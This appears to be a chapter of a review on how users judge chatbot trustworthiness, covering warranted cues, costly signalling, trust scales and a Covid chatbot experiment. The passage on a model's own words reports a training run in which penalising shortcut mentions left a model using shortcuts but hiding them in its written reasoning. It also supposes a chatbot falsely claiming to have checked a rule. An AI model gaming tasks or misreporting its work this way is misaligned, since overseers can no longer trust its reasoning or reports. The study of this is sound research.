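Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it is truthful, relevant and calibrated. A cue is truthful if the technology's creator uses it without intending to deceive, and relevant if it reflects the system's ability, intention or process. It is calibrated if it leads the intended users to trust that quality about as much as they should. Calibration is a matter of degree, and it is more likely if users can and will examine the cue carefully, or if the cue does not trigger a rule of thumb that is usually wrong.

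The table applies these conditions to three possible features of the benefits chatbot.

| Cue | Truthfulness | Relevance | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice: "We delete your questions when you close this chat." | Yes, if the city means to keep the promise | High for data handling, none for deadlines | Doubtful, since residents see the same words whether or not deletion works |
| Warm tone: "I know this is stressful. Let's sort it out together." | Unclear, since the words imply a concern that a program may not have | Very low, since designers can add warmth to an accurate or an inaccurate chatbot | Poor, if warmth raises trust in both equally |
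| Link to the municipal rule | Yes, if the city offers it as real support for the answer | High if the page supports the answer, low otherwise | Good for residents who read the rule, poor for those who take the link itself as proof |

Liao and Sundar list a link to an external website among the irrelevant cues. This makes sense when the link has nothing to do with how well the system works, but a link to the rule behind a deadline is directly relevant to whether the answer is right. An LLM can also link to a real page that does not support its answer, so a designer cannot judge whether a link is relevant without checking where it leads. The entries on calibration are predictions that experiments on warmth and sources can test.

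*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) treats trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep a particular "contract", such as giving correct deadlines or deleting questions. The system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person's trust is warranted if that capability causes it, so that changing the capability would change the trust.

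They illustrate the definition with a well-funded product that has both an accurate model and a polished interface because the same budget paid for both. A user who trusts the product because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model became inaccurate, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model is accurate and the user comes to no harm.

Researchers can apply this definition by measuring trust, changing the system's real quality, and measuring trust again. For instance, they could handicap the model or replace it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Experiments that vary a cue and the quality of advice independently are based on this idea.

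The privacy notice fails this test even when it is true, because residents would see the same words after an engineer switched on logging. The city could improve the notice by having its software generate it from the storage setting. Switching on logging would then change the text, and residents who read it could adjust their trust.

### Why an expensive cue can be better evidence

Truthfulness is the hardest condition for users to check, because a dishonest developer can copy an honest developer's words. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive" cues, drawing on the theory of costly signalling. Since animals and people can gain by deceiving each other, the theory predicts that evolution favours signals that are too difficult to produce for individuals who lack the advertised quality. Their examples for AI include audits, comprehensive documentation and certificates from established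 review boards.

A cue separates good systems from bad ones only if it costs honest developers less than they gain from being trusted and costs dishonest developers more than they gain. Suppose users' trust is worth €100,000 to any developer. Writing a privacy notice costs €50 whether or not the notice is true, so honest and dishonest developers alike have a reason to write one.

An audit could make applying for a badge financially worthwhile only for developers with good systems. Suppose each attempt costs €40,000, and that 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones pass. On average, a developer with a good system would spend about €44,000 to obtain a badge (40,000 ÷ 0.9), while a developer with a bad system would spend €200,000 (40,000 ÷ 0.2).

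Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is good once a user has seen the cue:

P(good | cue) = P(cue | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(cue | good) × P(good) + P(cue | bad) × P(bad)]

Take a resident who initially thinks that a chatbot is as likely to be good as bad, so that P(good) is 0.5. If 90% of good systems and 90% of bad ones display a privacy notice, seeing the notice leaves her where she started:

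0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

If every developer applies for the audit, the badge raises the probability to about 0.82:

0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

The badge would be even stronger evidence if developers of bad systems stayed away because applying was not worth it. But its strength as a reason for trust also depends on how many systems are good to begin with. If only one system in ten were good and every system applied, the badge would raise the probability that a system is good from 0.1 to just 0.33, so two out of three systems with a badge would be bad.

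By the signalling argument, an expensive cue is good evidence of a system's quality only if it is harder to produce for a bad system than for a good one. A celebrity advertisement doesn't meet this condition, because it costs the same for either. Liao and Sundar define expense broadly, as any investment a creator must make to present a cue believably, and they rate a user-friendly display of explanations as more expensive than an accuracy figure. The display is better evidence only if it is also harder to produce for a bad system.

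Liao and Sundar themselves warn that costly cues could marginalise smaller companies. In the audit example, if the resident believes that every developer applied, a missing badge lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.11, because most systems without one must have failed. An honest start-up that could not afford the €40,000 audit would lose just as much trust. If she knows that only a third of developers can afford an audit, regardless of how good their systems are, a missing badge lowers her estimate only to 0.43. But a badge still raises it to 0.82, so the large honest company keeps its advantage.

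Penalties for false claims could reduce this burden, because they cost honest developers almost nothing. Suppose a regulator detects one false privacy notice in ten and fines the developer €2 million. The expected cost of lying is then €200,000, which is more than trust is worth in this example. The €50 notice becomes informative, provided that developers expect the fine and users know about it. If the regulator detects only one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to €20,000 and lying becomes profitable again.

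### What gets lost between the system and the user

People can misjudge an AI system even when a cue is truthful and expensive to produce. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which builds on psychological research into how people judge each other's personalities. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so people infer it from signs such as talkativeness. Users likewise have to infer a system's actual trustworthiness from cues.

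In this model, the accuracy of the inference depends on four things:

- **Relevance** is how closely a cue relates to actual trustworthiness. A record of deletions on the city's servers would be highly relevant to privacy.
- **Availability** is whether users can get at the cue. Residents have no access to the deletion record.
- **Detection** is whether they notice it. The city might publish a summary of the record, but put it behind a faint link at the bottom of the page.
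- **Utilisation** is how they interpret and weigh it. A resident might find the summary but give more weight to a colleague's remark that the chatbot is fine.

The distinction is useful because each failure needs a different remedy. Adding another notice would not help a resident who overlooked the existing one.

Schlicker and colleagues also define actual trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. They imagine two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both want a skin cancer classifier to be at least 90% accurate. It is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the first patient. A single average accuracy figure on the screen could be correct and still mislead either of them. Scoring every user against the same target level of trust would miss this difference.

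Many cues reach users through other people. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish primary cues, which come directly from the system, from secondary cues, which come from someone else's assessment of it. For example, a developer reports an accuracy figure, a certifier issues a label based partly on that figure, a manager recommends the product because of the label, and an employee passes on the recommendation. Each judges by their own standards and may leave out information the next person needs.

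The audit badge is a secondary cue. An auditor might approve the chatbot because the city complies with data protection law, but the resident might care most that her caseworker cannot read her question. Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who see a "trustworthy AI" label may assume that the system meets their own standards and stop examining it. Few users have the time or expertise to assess a system themselves, so Schlicker and colleagues do not dismiss labels. They suggest that certifiers make their standards explicit.

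They also separate an accurate assessment from a justified one. A resident may read the notice, check the date of the audit and weigh both sensibly. If the model supplier secretly keeps copies of her questions, her belief about privacy is justified but inaccurate. A researcher who compared her belief only with the facts would record poor calibration, even though the resident made no mistake with the cues she had. In such a case, users need better information, and training them to be more critical would not help.

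### When more trustworthy systems earn less trust

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that meeting the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI could make users trust chatbots less. They attribute trust in chatbots mainly to fluent language, human-like warmth, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. In their view, users assume that a chatbot that answers fluently is competent, and transparency about its error rates or use of personal data could weaken that impression, so not knowing these things can sustain trust.

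The argument fits dual-process theory. Relying on fluency is a problem because current LLMs write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong. Like the privacy notice in the signalling example, which 90% of good systems and 90% of bad ones display, fluency should hardly change anyone's estimate of accuracy.

However, Gulati and Oliver's argument is conceptual and draws on earlier studies, and they call for research to measure the gap they describe. Their claim is also more plausible for some requirements than for others. Disclosing weaknesses could well reduce trust, but technical robustness should make a chatbot more consistent, which they say is one of the features users trust. Liao and Sundar's model also suggests that disclosing a weakness could lower trust in a system's ability while raising trust in its makers' intentions.

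If the argument is right, a fall in trust after a disclosure may correct trust that was too high. But a company that publishes its error rate may lose customers to an equally unreliable rival that doesn't publish its own. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople who serve the goals of the organisation that deploys them, and they want companies to disclose commercial aims as well as technical limits.

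### Whether a model's own words can be warranted cues

People create notices and badges, but an LLM chatbot also generates sentences about itself, such as "I checked the current rule", "I'm not certain" or "I care about your privacy". MATCH is hard to apply to these sentences because Liao and Sundar define truthfulness by the intentions of the technology's creator. The city might not intend to deceive anyone, yet its chatbot could still generate a false claim to have checked a rule. A test of truthfulness for generated text has to compare the sentence with what the system did.

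Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which looks like a promising cue because it seems to show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Miller call trust based on a system's reasoning "intrinsic trust". It requires that the user understands the system's true reasoning process and that this process matches the user's idea of good reasoning. Written reasoning that omits an important step therefore cannot provide a sound basis for intrinsic trust.

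Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; relevant passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) contains evidence that training can cause such omissions. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalised shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

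During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

If one solution in five contains a shortcut, and the reasoning mentions a shortcut only when there is one, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a solution contains a shortcut its reasoning doesn't mention. Among solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut, about 3% contain one at the rate of silent shortcuts seen at the start of training, and about 8% at the rate seen at the end. The reasoning looks cleaner after training, but the absence of any mention of a shortcut is weaker evidence that the solution doesn't contain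 one.

This was one small run, and it concerned reasoning during training rather than replies to the public. But it suggests a risk in training a chatbot to sound trustworthy. If the city's supplier penalised every answer that admitted to guessing, the chatbot might guess just as often but admit it less.

A model's words can still be warranted cues if someone checks them against outcomes. City staff could verify the chatbot's answers to a sample of residents' real questions. If 30% of the deadlines given with "I'm not certain" were wrong, compared with 4% of the others, the warning would be relevant. Jacovi and Miller call trust based on such observed behaviour extrinsic, and note that it is only as good as the evaluation behind it. The city would have to repeat the check whenever its supplier changed the model. Staff could not check "I care about your privacy" in this way, because it contains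 no specific claim to compare with the chatbot's behaviour.

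## Measuring trust with questionnaires

City staff can't work out from a chatbot's logs how much residents trust it. Most researchers ask people directly. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The usual tool is a scale, a set of statements (called items) that people rate, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher averages the ratings into a score. Such self-report measures fit the definition of trust as an attitude. The meaning of a score depends on how researchers chose the items and what they checked afterwards.

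### How researchers build a scale

Researchers start with a definition and a pool of candidate items. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 items on competence, benevolence, integrity (which included truthfulness), social and emotional responsiveness, and transparency. They tried the items on 127 people, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, and revised the wording.

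The next step is usually exploratory factor analysis, in which researchers look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between items. An item's loading on a factor expresses how closely the two are related, with values near 0 meaning hardly at all and values near 1 very closely. In a survey of 455 people, Lai and colleagues found three factors, which they named instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust. The two integrity items loaded mainly on the instrumental factor, at 0.585 and 0.424, alongside the competence items, rather than forming their own factor. The researchers dropped both integrity items and two benevolence items, which left the scale with no questions about honesty.

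This does not show that people ignore honesty when deciding whether to trust AI. Two items are rarely enough to establish a separate factor, and people may rate honesty and competence alike when thinking about "generative AI tools" in general. Privacy and accountability also came up in the interviews, but Lai and colleagues treated them as conditions surrounding trust and left them out of the scale.

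Confirmatory factor analysis then tests the structure on new people. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and calculates how well this model reproduces the correlations between items. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least about 0.95, and the RMSEA, which should be below about 0.06. Among 479 further respondents, the three-factor model had a CFI of 0.967 and an RMSEA of 0.071, compared with 0.767 and 0.179 for a single-factor model. The three-factor model therefore fit much better, although its RMSEA was still above the recommended limit.

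Researchers also check that a scale is reliable and valid. A reliable scale gives consistent scores, across its items or when the same people answer again later. A valid scale measures what it was designed to measure. One test of validity is whether scores differ between systems that deserve different levels of trust. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States videos of chatbots and automated vehicles. One chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while another claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. On a seven-point scale, mean trust was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the other. The scale clearly detects incompetence, but no video showed an accurate but dishonest chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scale would detect a moral failing.

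Finally, researchers who want to compare groups need measurement invariance, which means that a scale works the same way in each group. They usually test it in stages:

- **Structure:** the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
- **Loadings:** each item is equally closely related to its factor in both groups.
- **Intercepts:** people with the same level of trust give an item the same rating, whichever group they belong to.

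Suppose the Polish translation of "The chatbot has integrity" sounds weaker than the Turkish one and so is easier to agree with. Polish-speaking residents would then score higher even if both groups trusted the chatbot equally. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, tested a new scale in China and the United States. The scale's structure and loadings matched across the two countries, but some items' intercepts differed. The paper describes the scale as invariant across cultures. That conclusion is too broad because a difference in the countries' raw averages could partly reflect those items. Lai and colleagues leave tests of invariance to future research.

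The same problem can arise in an experiment on an ethical cue, such as a notice that a chatbot is a machine. People who read the notice may interpret "The chatbot is sincere" differently from people who think a clerk is typing. A difference in ratings would then reflect how people understood the statement as well as how much they trusted the chatbot.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

The most widely reported figure for a scale's reliability is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items,

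α = [k ÷ (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)]

Variance measures how far values spread around their average. In this invented example, five residents rate three items from 1 to 5.

| Resident | "The chatbot is dependable" | "I am confident in the chatbot" | "I can trust the chatbot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
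| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 12.8 |

The item variances add up to 4.8 and the variance of the totals is 12.8, so alpha is (3 ÷ 2) × (1 − 4.8 ÷ 12.8) ≈ 0.94. Residents who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too, which spread the totals far apart. If the three items had been unrelated, the variance of the totals would have been 4.8 and alpha would have been zero. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 or 0.8 as acceptable.

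A high alpha does not show that a scale measures trust, because alpha is calculated only from the ratings. If the same residents had given the same ratings to "The text is easy to read", "The chatbot is polite" and "The chatbot is quick", alpha would still be 0.94.

It does not even show that the items measure one thing. When items have equal variances, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation r:

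α = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Suppose a scale has six performance items and six moral items, and that items correlate at 0.6 within each set and not at all between the sets. The average correlation across all pairs is then about 0.27, and Cronbach's alpha is 0.82. The scale would pass the usual test even though its total score combines two unrelated attitudes.

Choosing the scale with the highest alpha might also exclude the items most relevant to an ethical cue. Everett and colleagues warn that scales made up only of performance items may have higher reliability estimates than scales that include moral trust.

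### The main scales

Researchers into human-AI interaction most often use the trust in automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, long before LLM chatbots. In 2019, Gulati, Sousa and Lamas published a human-computer trust scale based on ideas about trust between people. Malle and Ullman's multidimensional measure of 2021, designed for robots, is the source of the division between performance trust and moral trust. The S-TIAS, a short trust in automation scale published in 2025, takes a few seconds to complete. Sun and colleagues developed the Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS) for generative AI and tested it in China and the United States.

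| Scale | Origin | Items | Dimensions | Sample item | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation scale | 2000, automated systems | 12 | One in the original; trust and distrust in later analyses | "The system is deceptive" | Mixes performance and morality; a single total fits the data poorly |
| Human-computer trust scale | 2019, technology in general | 12 | Benevolence, competence, perceived risk, trust | "I believe that (—) will act in my best interest" | No separate integrity subscale |
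| Multidimensional measure of trust | 2021, robots | 16 | Performance (reliability, capability); moral (sincerity, ethicality) | "Authentic" | Some words may sound odd for software; moral subscales less consistent than performance ones |
| S-TIAS | 2025, automation and AI assistants | 3 | One | "I am confident in the AI assistant" | No moral items |
| HAITS | 2025, generative AI | 22 | Affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, perceived risk | "AI is my close friend" | Some items concern attachment or speed; only partly invariant across countries |

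Sun and colleagues assembled 63 items from existing scales and added nine from interviews and focus groups. They reduced these 72 items to 22 using answers from 1,546 people, then confirmed the four factors with another 1,426 people. The model fitted well (CFI 0.956, RMSEA 0.055).

The questionnaire's items fit some chatbots better than others. The affective trust item "I feel that the AI is a part of me" might suit a companion app, but a resident could trust the benefits chatbot completely and still disagree with that statement. One benevolence item comes close to privacy. It is about whether a person could confide in the AI and know that it would not discuss their concerns with others. But this covers only the AI's discretion, and the city and its suppliers decide who can read the conversation.

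The researchers also grouped respondents with similar patterns of scores and found six profiles.

| Profile | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | Highest trust overall, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on all four factors |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling competence trust, little affective trust, low benevolence and integrity |
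| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High competence trust, little affective trust, low perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust, high perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust and high perceived risk |

These shares describe online panel members who had used generative AI, not either country's whole population. They do suggest that people with similar competence trust can differ greatly in other respects.

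Choosing among scales is becoming harder. Lai and colleagues list eight recent measures for generative AI and related systems, with dimensions ranging from user control to "symbolic bonding". One measure includes the suspension of critical judgement as part of trust, so a chatbot that works well by encouraging users to check its answers might score lower on it.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

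Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, so they treated the two as opposite ends of a single dimension. Their scale has five unfavourable items, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven favourable ones. Researchers who follow the original method reverse the scores on the unfavourable items (so that 7 becomes 1) and average all twelve.

Scharowski and colleagues found that this single score described their data poorly. A one-factor model had a CFI of 0.887 and an RMSEA of 0.157. Separate factors for trust and distrust improved these to 0.952 and 0.103, although the RMSEA was still above their target of 0.06. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of −1.

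They argue that people can feel trust and distrust at once, especially towards systems that do many things. A resident might trust the benefits chatbot to find deadlines but distrust its handling of her data. If she averaged 6 out of 7 on the favourable items and 6 on the unfavourable ones, her combined score would be 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone who had never used the chatbot and ticked 4 throughout. The combined score therefore barely distinguishes strong mixed views from no views.

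The two factors may partly reflect how people respond to wording rather than a real difference between trust and distrust, since all the distrust items are unfavourable and all the trust items favourable. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the distinction justified by theory and by the links with emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two correlations for each type of feeling should have been about equal in size.

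That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the positive correlation is the larger one in both pairs, and respondents who tend to rate everything highly would produce the same pattern. A better test would vary wording independently of content by adding items such as "I see no reason to be suspicious of the chatbot" and "The chatbot is unreliable". If answers still grouped by content, the case for two attitudes would be much stronger. Until such a test is done, it is sensible to report separate scores, which discards no information whichever explanation is right.

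### Whether wording inflates scores

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Its effect on a trust score depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable items. Suppose a respondent rates every item one point higher than she otherwise would. On the S-TIAS, where all three items are favourable, her average score rises by a full point. On Jian's scale, which has seven favourable items and five unfavourable ones, it rises by only 0.17 when the unfavourable items are reverse-scored.

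If the researcher reports trust and distrust separately, both scores rise by a full point. Acquiescence can therefore make people appear to trust and distrust a system at the same time. Some of the 3.7% whom Sun and colleagues call high-risk trusters may simply agree with most statements. Unfavourable items only partly correct for this, because people sometimes overlook or misread them.

Neither Sun's team nor Scharowski's randomly split its sample between opposite wordings of the questionnaire items, so their data cannot show how much habitual agreement affected the scores. This bias matters most for claims about levels of trust, such as "residents trust the chatbot at 4.1 out of 5". In an experiment with random assignment, habitual agreers should be spread evenly between the versions with and without a cue, so the difference between the versions should be largely unaffected.

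The scale by Lai and colleagues has a different wording problem. Its three transparency items all begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and end with a condition: that the tools explain how they work, explain their outputs, or provide sources. Few people would object to sources, and even someone who distrusts AI because it doesn't provide them can agree with that item. Someone who rates AI's capability and warmth at 1 and the transparency items at 5 gets an overall trust score of 2.3, and more than half of that score comes from the transparency items. When the researchers analysed all three dimensions together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often. The researchers acknowledge that the conditional wording may elicit a different kind of response.

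This is a serious fault for research on cues. If the benefits chatbot began linking to the municipal rules, a resident could still agree that sources would increase her trust, and her score would not change.

### Reliability items and improvised questions

Trust is an attitude of the user, but many items in trust scales describe the system, as in "The system is reliable", and so measure perceived trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues think it is difficult, and perhaps not even desirable, to separate trust from perceived trustworthiness, because an assessment of performance can itself be a form of trust. That is reasonable for a calculator, but a resident may consider a chatbot's answers reliable and still be unwilling to type in anything about her lodger. A scale about reliability would record her as trusting the chatbot.

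Recent studies still tend to measure trust in a system's performance. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) uses eight items on subjects such as functionality, predictability, reliability and efficiency. Only the items on security and suspicion come close to measuring moral trust. The paper reports the results as percentages, which can mislead, because a trust score of 80% doesn't mean that users expect the system to be right 80% of the time.

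Other items also depend on attitudes to something besides AI. TILLMI, a scale for trust in LLMs used in the dataset paper *Talk2AI* (2026), includes the item "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people". A person who lost faith in people would score higher on this item without trusting LLMs any more.

Many researchers measure trust without an established scale. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on trust between humans and robots. Nine of them (26.5%) used questions their researchers had made up, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", while seven (20.6%) used a validated scale. Ten (29.4%) did not define trust. Six of the 34 were literature reviews, so the share using improvised questions was closer to a third among papers that collected data. The review excluded chatbots, for which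 the figures may differ.

An improvised question can match a cue more closely than any general scale. But its results are hard to compare with those of other studies, and nobody has checked whether respondents understand it as intended.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of validated scales, often without retesting them. Some studies use only part of a scale. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated their trust in a chatbot on three of the twelve items in Jian's scale. A shorter version saves time, but evidence that the full scale is valid does not automatically apply to it.

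What a questionnaire measures also depends on what participants are rating. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of trust in almost-human agents. Most used subjective measures, and most showed participants still images or hypothetical scenarios, with little live interaction. People who look at a picture have nothing at stake, so by Lee and See's definition their ratings are closer to a first impression than to trust.

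### A published alpha that did not hold

Reliability is a property of the answers a particular group gives, so a scale that was reliable in one setting can be unreliable in another. Raiche, Dauphinais and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing acceptance and trust of chatbots*, studied 112 criminology students in Canada learning to assess young offenders' risk of reoffending. The students interviewed a chatbot with an on-screen body that played a young man on probation, then completed a six-item trust questionnaire. The questionnaire's alpha was 0.30 in this study, compared with a published value of 0.71.

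An alpha of 0.71 for six items corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.29, using the formula based on average correlations. An alpha of 0.30 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.07, so the students' answers to one item barely predicted their answers to another.

The wording of the items may explain this. Under "benevolence", students rated whether the chatbot had understood their questions, whether its answers were clear and whether the interview was pleasant. Under "credibility", they rated whether the chatbot was credible, whether it should be part of training and whether it should be compulsory. A student could easily find the software frustrating and still want future classes to use it.

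The setting was also new, since the questionnaire's developers had validated it with 318 patients who had sleep disorders. For the criminology students, "credible" could mean that the chatbot played an offender convincingly, which may well involve lying.

The scoring raises further doubts. Raiche and colleagues describe answers from 1 to 5 but give a range of 0 to 18 for the total, when six such answers would total between 6 and 30. Also, 26 students strongly agreed that the chatbot had understood their questions, but only one chose plain "agree". This unusual gap may be due to an error in recording or coding the answers.

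The researchers nevertheless analysed the two halves of the questionnaire and concluded that trust depends partly on the user's characteristics. They tested whether each of 16 characteristics correlated with each half. Of these 32 correlations, only the one between current anxiety and credibility (0.22) was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of 32 tests should be significant by chance. The study provides useful evidence about what frustrated students, but it supports no firm conclusion about who trusts the chatbot.

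### Choosing a scale for an ethical cue

An overall trust score can hide the change that an ethical cue is meant to produce. In *Supporting mental health self-care discovery through a chatbot* (Moilanen, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023), 80 students looked for self-care methods, half on a web page and half through a chatbot that opened the same page. All completed Jian's scale. Chatbot users gave lower ratings for "The system provides security" (3.93 against 4.60 out of 7) and "The system has integrity" (4.25 against 5.00), but overall trust hardly differed (4.64 against 4.87).

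Scoring the favourable and unfavourable items separately shows why. The chatbot scored 0.50 lower on the seven favourable items, but its distrust score on the five unfavourable ones was also slightly lower, at 2.56 against 2.70. Averaging all twelve reduced the gap to 0.23, which obscures the larger difference on the favourable items. The researchers suspect that privacy worries lowered the two ratings, perhaps because the chatbot asked users for a nickname.

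The two differences are only suggestive, however. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. Moilanen and colleagues did not correct for this, and neither result (p = 0.042 and p = 0.014) would remain significant after the standard correction. A researcher interested in security and integrity should name them as the main outcomes before collecting data.

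A performance scale such as the S-TIAS has a more basic limitation. It may show no effect if a privacy notice convinces residents that the city is honest but doesn't change their view of the deadlines. If the score does rise, the notice may have raised performance trust without justification.

Malle and Ullman's multidimensional measure is the best fit for most ethical cues because it has separate subscales for performance and moral trust. Researchers should report the four subscales separately and predict which ones a cue should change. They also need at least one item about the specific claim. The last column of the table below gives example wording.

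| Cue | Change to expect if users read it correctly | Specific item to add |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | Ethicality rises; reliability and capability stay the same | "The city deletes my questions when I close the chat." |
| Link to the rule | Sincerity rises; reliability rises only if the rule supports the answer | "The linked page supports this answer." |
| Admission of uncertainty | Sincerity rises; reliability falls for that answer | "This answer may be wrong." |

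A single overall trust score is a poor choice because it can hide a cue's effects, most clearly when an agent admits uncertainty. If the admission raised sincerity ratings by half a point and lowered reliability ratings by half a point, the average would not change, and the cue would appear to have had no effect even though it had worked as intended.

Users may not separate moral qualities as finely as theorists do. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues, with items on benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them. The combined factor had an alpha of 0.94 and the competence factor 0.95. Competence remained distinct. These results support the broad division between performance and moral trust, but give less reason to expect that a fairness statement and a privacy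 notice will produce different patterns of scores on a general scale.

Everett and colleagues list a 30-item alternative for fairness or transparency cues, with subscales for unbiasedness, integrity, transparency, ability and vigilance ("I am careful when using" the system). Measuring vigilance is valuable because a good cue might lead people to trust a chatbot more but still check its answers. None of these subscales shows whom people trust. In Lai and colleagues' interviews, worries about privacy and accountability were mostly about platforms and developers. Researchers studying the benefits chatbot should therefore include separate questions about the city, similar to the item "The developers are trustworthy" in a 19-item questionnaire that Everett and colleagues also list.

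### What ratings can establish

Self-report is the most direct way to learn whether a cue changed an attitude, and which part of it. With random assignment and a suitable scale, researchers can find out whether a privacy notice raised moral trust without changing performance trust. Counts of clicks or accepted answers cannot separate the two, because a resident may follow the chatbot's advice out of either kind of trust.

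Ratings alone cannot show whether a cue has brought trust to the right level. Suppose residents rate their trust in a city chatbot's answers at 3.1 out of 5 when the answers include an uncertainty warning and 4.2 when they don't. If the answers with warnings are wrong more often, trust has moved in the right direction, but a rating of 3.1 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Researchers could instead ask, "Out of 100 answers like this one, how many do you expect to be right?" If residents say 90 and only 70 are right, they are overconfident by 20 points. Moral trust has no comparable unit, so researchers can do little more than compare residents' beliefs about specific facts with the city's records.

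Alipour and colleagues also describe an experiment in which participants tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human, but their use of its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

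## Experiments that ask users to rate chatbots with ethical cues

Researchers can test whether an ethical cue changes trust by giving some people a chatbot with the cue and others the same chatbot without it, then comparing their ratings. Hofeditz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Crisis Communication in Public Institutions*, set up such an experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic. They wanted to know how public bodies could use chatbots to answer urgent questions without losing people's trust.

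### Two Covid-19 chatbots

The researchers built two text chatbots that took their information from a German health ministry website about the pandemic and followed largely the same conversation pattern. The neutral version was called "Covid Assistant". The other, "German Health Assistant", had ethical cues for five principles, taken mainly from the EU expert group's guidelines and related work. The researchers also wrote questionnaire items to measure how far users thought a chatbot respected each principle.

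| Principle | Cue in the "German Health Assistant" | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Gender-neutral language wherever possible | "The chatbot is free of bias" |
| Transparency | Links to more information about the content and the chatbot | "The chatbot makes it clear where it retrieves its information from" |
| Accountability | The same links | "The chatbot provides the ability to report problems with the chatbot" |
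| Security and data privacy | Notices of compliance with EU data protection law | "The chatbot prevents unauthorized access to data" |
| Respect for autonomy | Asks before starting the dialogue and waits for the user | "The chatbot does not take decision-making away from users" |

Participants came from online communities. Each used a randomly assigned chatbot for three tasks, such as finding out about mutations of the virus. They then named the organisation they thought was behind the chatbot, said whether they could trust it, and gave a first judgement of the chatbot's trustworthiness. Next, they answered 34 items on the five principles, followed by the human-computer trust scale with one extra item, "I can trust the chatbot". When the paper appeared, 157 people had taken part and the researchers had analysed data from 101 of them.

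The analysis used linear regression to find the formula that best predicted people's trust scores from their ratings of the chatbot on five ethical principles. Each coefficient is the expected difference in trust between two people whose ratings on that principle differ by one point and whose other four ratings are the same.

| Rating | Coefficient | t | p as printed | p that matches t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
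| Fairness | 0.15 | 2.06 | .000 | .042 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 2.63 | .042 | .010 |
| Security and data privacy | 0.48 | 4.41 | .010 | below .001 |
| Accountability | 0.20 | 2.56 | .012 | .012 |
| Respect for autonomy | −0.02 | −0.32 | .748 | .748 |

The last column gives corrected p-values. In a single regression, a t-value further from zero always has a smaller p-value, so the printed p-values for fairness, transparency and security cannot be right. They seem to be in the wrong rows. All three corrected values are still below the usual threshold of .05, but fairness changes from one of the strongest results to the weakest of the four significant ones, and security becomes the strongest.

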